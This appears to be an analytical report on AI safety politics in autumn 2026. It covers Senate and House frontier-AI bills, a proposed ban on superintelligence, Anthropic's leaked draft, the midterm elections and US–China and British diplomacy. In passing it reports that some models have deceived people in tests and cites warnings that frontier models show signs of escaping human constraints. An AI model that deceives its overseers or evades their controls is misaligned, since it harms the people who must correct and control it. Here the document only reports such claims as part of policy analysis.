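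On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and one other assessor. It presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and did not mention Altman's promise of 12 September. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the terms fall short of employee-level access. He suspects that OpenAI is quietly retreating from Altman's stronger pledge, though he hopes that this first phase will lead to more.

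The Accord was the broadest and loosest commitment. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page document beside Trump on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

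These promises were compatible with business as usual. On the day of the signing, OpenAI launched a range of products that let AI act more independently, including a personal assistant. Altman also said that OpenAI would delay its share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". But the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, so the delay would not leave it without money.

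On 30 November, Amodei (2026) published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace overall. He described Anthropic's own measures as "first steps" that it hoped to formalise. He still considered a pause infeasible and undesirable, but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

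### How long the attention lasted

Attention was most intense for about three weeks, from Coxon's posts to the signing of the Accord. *America's great AI freakout has begun* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that by 12 September, worries that AI could wipe out civilisation had reached offices and dinner tables. Some commentators quickly tired of the subject. On 20 September, Robbins (2026) complained in *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now* that elites were obsessed with the end of the world while most people had bigger problems. The autumn's election polls also showed that most people were more concerned about other problems.

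Search data is harder to interpret. *Trump's super intelligence is rapidly catching up in the USA* (Cawley, 2026) reported on 13 October that American searches for "super intelligence" had tripled while interest in "AI" was falling. The rise mostly reflects Trump's order of 29 September that the federal government call AI "Super Intelligence", rather than growing alarm about the superintelligence Coxon warned about. Cawley found no similar rise in other countries, where the warnings had also made headlines. The fall in searches for "AI" may mean that the excitement was fading, or that Americans had started using another search term. Most people who search for "AI" are probably looking for a chatbot in any case.

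A better measure would be a weekly count of news stories mentioning AI and human extinction from August to December, compared with searches for the same words, but nobody seems to have published one. Without it, the best evidence of what happened after September comes from people who were already involved. METR, OpenAI and Amodei all published on the subject in November, and PauseAI's rally that month was far larger than the September protest in San Francisco. Organised interest clearly outlasted the front-page coverage, but it is less certain that the general public's interest did.

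The Existential Risk Observatory asked its open question about extinction in August, just before the warnings began. If it asks again in 2027, the results will show whether three weeks of front-page warnings made more people aware of the danger, which the events of 2023 mostly failed to do.

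## Bills, elections and diplomacy after September 2026

By early December 2026 Congress had passed no law on the dangers of frontier AI. The four main proposals before it all grew out of work that began before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. Democrats won both houses in November, after a campaign in which discussion of AI was mostly about jobs, electricity bills and children's chatbots. The American, Chinese and British governments spoke more openly about keeping AI under human control, but agreed to no binding limit on it.

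### Two bipartisan bills from before the warnings

The Senate bill had unusually powerful backers: Republican majority leader John Thune, Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), negotiators were debating a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

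Under a duty of care, legislators don't have to predict the next danger. A landlord must keep the stairs reasonably safe even though no statute lists every possible hazard. Courts know roughly what a safe staircase looks like, but nobody has settled what counts as a reasonable precaution against an AI system that might escape human control. Anthropic's head of alignment science had just said that the company had no plan yet for superintelligence.

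On 30 July, more than five weeks before Coxon resigned, Klobuchar said that she and Thune would advance a bill on AI risks "immediately" after the August recess, as Whitford (2026) reported in *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor*. LaCasse (2026), citing a Semafor report of 10 September, wrote that the resignation had largely motivated the bill. It may have given the bill new urgency, but it cannot have been the origin. Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had nearly agreed on a text when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to a report that Newsquawk relayed in *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*. Anthropic wanted the bill to require developers to disclose risks publicly, but objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to obtain injunctions, orders that could stop a company from doing something.

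The bill lost momentum in September 2026, while warnings of extinction were on the front pages. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that the senators might introduce the bill the following week. Six days later, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance of action before the midterms as "essentially shut". By 29 September the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). The talks might have collapsed sooner without the warnings, but the warnings were not enough to produce an agreement.

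In the House, Republican Jay Obernolte had introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, with Democrat Lori Trahan among its cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) explains that a developer's duties would depend on its size. The largest would have to publish safety frameworks, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The bill would thus mainly make companies disclose what they are doing, although it also includes some authority to respond to emergencies.

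Specialists had more visible influence on this bill than the public did. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden many state AI laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026), a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, called its safety provisions the best in any federal proposal so far, but judged the draft worse than nothing as written because the override was so broad. Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising it and narrowed the override. *What They're Saying*, published by Trahan's office, quotes Bullock calling the new version "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". He also expected it to be difficult to pass.

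Bullock says the mood in Washington changed in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. He noticed the change most in Trump administration officials, who had spent months dismissing concerns about national security. By his account, the model's abilities swayed officials months before most people had heard of Coxon or the July statement by AI companies' staff.

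The break-in at Hugging Face had a more specific effect. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported on 24 August that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted the bill to cover the containment of models and wanted a committee to take it up in September. On 16 September ten House members from both parties wrote to their leaders urging them to act. The press release from Lori Trahan's office, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), cites both the break-in and insiders' warnings of "existential risks". The passages it quotes from the letter are more cautious, referring to "warning shots" and to protecting infrastructure and the financial system. Legislators who took the warnings seriously apparently still thought their colleagues would find the risk of a hacked bank more persuasive than the risk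 of extinction.

### A ban on superintelligence

Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, proposed by far the strongest bill and the one that deals most directly with existential risk. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency has written safety rules. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

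The bill would outlaw any system that fits either part of its two-part definition. The first part covers AI able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", which is close to what Bostrom meant by an existential risk. The second covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. That is a much lower standard than superintelligence in the usual sense. Developers could argue for years over whether models already on sale in 2026 met it, and the new agency would have to supervise the destruction of any that did.

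Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he looked forward to medical breakthroughs. But Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill also bans systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to deceive humans, modify their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction. Some current models have deceived people in tests, so a strict regulator could apply the ban to existing products.

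Sanders and Casar announced the bill on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned, and unveiled it on the 23rd. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Bernie Sanders's office, cites as reasons that summer's break-ins and the companies' earlier promises to stop if their technology outran their safeguards. The September warnings made it easier to find supporters inside the industry. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself, as saying that the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

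Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that was struggling to agree on much milder rules. Even Brendan Steinhauser, an ally who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, preferred "a more measured approach", though he praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously. The bill may still be useful if it makes audits and incident reports look moderate by comparison.

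### Anthropic's leaked draft

On 16 October *Politico* published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to legislators. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill's main power would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would assess the companies and their models, and report any such risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. A company could pay its own evaluators if the payment did not depend on their findings.

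Extinction would easily exceed the draft's threshold of 50 people, but the danger must also be "imminent". In November, METR found that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold but posed a low risk of catastrophe. Under the draft, that finding would not allow the government to block anything. If the danger came from a model that hid its intentions, officials might have no proof that it was imminent until they could no longer stop it.

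Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes safety advocates as "viscerally angry" about the draft. It would have required the government to prove imminent risk to a court, and it would not have required evaluators to have a licence. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. He also feared that Congress would lose interest in the subject after passing a weak law.

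Anthropic replied that these were "sensible policies" it had been advocating since June, which would mean they originated well before the public alarm. The company conceded that the wording on state laws was imprecise and promised to rewrite it. Its draft would have allowed the government to intervene only in an emergency, which fits its objection to an ongoing injunction power in the Senate bill. Such a narrow power might also have a better chance of getting President Trump's signature. By 30 November Dario Amodei was publicly making a much stronger demand, for legal speed limits on AI that improves itself.

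| Proposal | Central power | Earliest sign of work | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | Demand proof of reasonable precautions, block unsafe models | By July | Not law; talks had stalled in September |
| FRONTIER Act | Require audits and incident reports | Discussion draft in about early June | Not law |
| Sanders and Casar | Ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI | Announced 3 September | Not law |
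| Anthropic's draft | Block a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Policies advocated since June | Anthropic had promised a revision |

### What voters meant by AI

The Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 after winning both houses by wide margins. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, calls AI a newly prominent issue. It reports that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, utility bills blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots, but does not list extinction among these issues.

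In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters reportedly called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, published in the newsletter Transformer, concluded that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Both can be true, because voters can call several issues major factors, and an issue changes a result only if it changes how people vote. Suppose 56 of 100 voters call AI a major factor and 31 of them vote for the Democrat. If all 31 would have voted for her anyway because of grocery prices, she gained no votes from AI.

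The 56% also comes from a question that prompted people with two subjects at once. Someone who opposes a data centre planned behind her house would count towards it even if she has never heard anyone say that AI could cause human extinction. When Pew asked Americans in July what candidates should discuss, without suggesting topics, 2% mentioned technology or AI. Some of the difference may be because AI became more important to voters after September, but the wording of the two questions could explain much of it. Transformer's judgement is the better guide to what decided the election, partly because a publication about AI policy has no obvious reason to play the subject down.

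Campaign groups spent money on both sides. According to Transformer, those linked to the AI industry did poorly and those favouring safety did well. This is weak evidence about voters, because a group's record depends on which races it enters, and any group that mainly backed Democrats would look effective in a Democratic landslide. The results could matter more for legislators, who now have less reason to fear the industry's money.

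Data centres are the AI issue most likely to have decided votes. In a poll reported shortly before the election, most respondents opposed having one in their own community. But a council that rejects one because of noise or electricity prices is not expressing a view on superintelligence, and the company can usually build elsewhere. Rejections would slow AI development only if there were enough of them to make computing power scarce.

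### Whether this is a mandate on extinction risk

A legislator who fears extinction could argue that the election gives her a mandate, even if many voters had other worries, because voters rarely say why a law should be passed. People with different worries can support the same restriction. In the Public First poll, more Americans wanted AI development to pause than saw a significant or almost certain risk to humanity. Sanders had tried to link data centres and AI safety in an earlier bill with Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, which would halt construction of AI data centres until Congress passed a safety law. People who supported that bill out of anger at electricity prices would also be helping to bring about rules on existential risk.

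But Congress can satisfy most of these voters far more easily by making data centres pay for their own power lines, limiting what chatbots may say to children and funding retraining for people who lose their jobs. These might be good laws, but none would stop a company from training a system it could not control. Trippenbach and colleagues' strategy of mobilising people over jobs and children has the same weakness, because these laws could satisfy those people too.

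The election is therefore better understood as allowing legislators to act on extinction risk than as requiring them to. Those who already worry about extinction can now vote for audits or limits, and the rest can concentrate on electricity prices, without much fear of the voters. Transformer considered strong AI legislation much more likely after the election, which is consistent with this. The members who lead on the issue would decide how much of that legislation dealt with extinction.

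### Washington, Beijing and Manchester

On 22 September, Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". After President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington the same week, however, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, Axios reported.

The channel could be useful if, for example, a Chinese company's AI agents accidentally broke into an American hospital's computers. Beijing could tell Washington it was an accident before anyone there mistook it for an attack. But the channel would not make such accidents less likely. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, had asked for considerably more, an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards".

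Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. The two governments could later disagree about what, if anything, they had promised.

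That month *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Chinese leaders do not face competitive elections or answer to American voters, so the models' behaviour and the American warnings are likelier reasons for the essay than voter pressure. The essay is not a policy, and it would suit China to appear responsible while Trump talked of winning. But it weakens the argument that the United States must ignore the danger because China does.

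Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, made the most detailed proposal. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by his office on 30 November, he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI could soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

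Like the Bletchley agreements of 2023, Burnham's compact relies on principles, but it differs from them in making loss of human control its central concern. Its weakness is that the G20 works by consensus and includes the United States, whose president had just denounced global control of AI. Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, although Labour had promised in 2024 to introduce binding rules for the most powerful models and a parliamentary committee had called for a bill in September. Waiting for the G20 to agree could allow the government to keep supporting regulation without passing any.

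### What was ready and what was missing

The results of the autumn were heavily weighted towards words:

| Kind of result | By early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Laws passed | None by Congress on frontier AI |
| Institutions created | A US–China dialogue and incident channel, both announced; a British cabinet committee on AI, which Burnham will chair |
| Money committed | Mainly from companies, including the $1 billion each that Anthropic and Accenture expect to invest in evaluation |
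| Statements made | The White House Accord, the House members' letter, the leaders' remarks in Shenzhen, the proposal for a Manchester Compact |

In September Everett and Gold thought the window for Congress had nearly shut, because few working days remained before an election. A month later Hashim wrote that the AI policy window felt wide open, referring to the general appetite for regulation. In John Kingdon's sense, a policy window requires a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political will. Congress had the first two, since legislators of both parties recognised the problem and the FRONTIER Act was a finished proposal that experts had already improved.

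Trump was the largest obstacle to AI regulation. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) linked the lack of consensus in mid-September to his opposition to regulation, and the election did not remove that opposition. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses, so a strong bill would need either his signature or many Republican votes. He has shown he will accept voluntary promises, and his talk of joint guardrails with China may make it harder for him to reject every guardrail at home.

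People who wanted a law also still disagreed about two questions. One was whether a federal law should override state laws, which mattered most to California because its rules were already in force. The other was whether the government should be able to stop a model before the danger is imminent. Public alarm does little to settle either question, because frightened voters are unlikely to have views on legal details such as injunctions.

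Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats will control the Senate's timetable instead of Thune, and they will have promises to keep on prices and health care as well as on AI. They can reuse a text that experts have spent months correcting, if they give it floor time.
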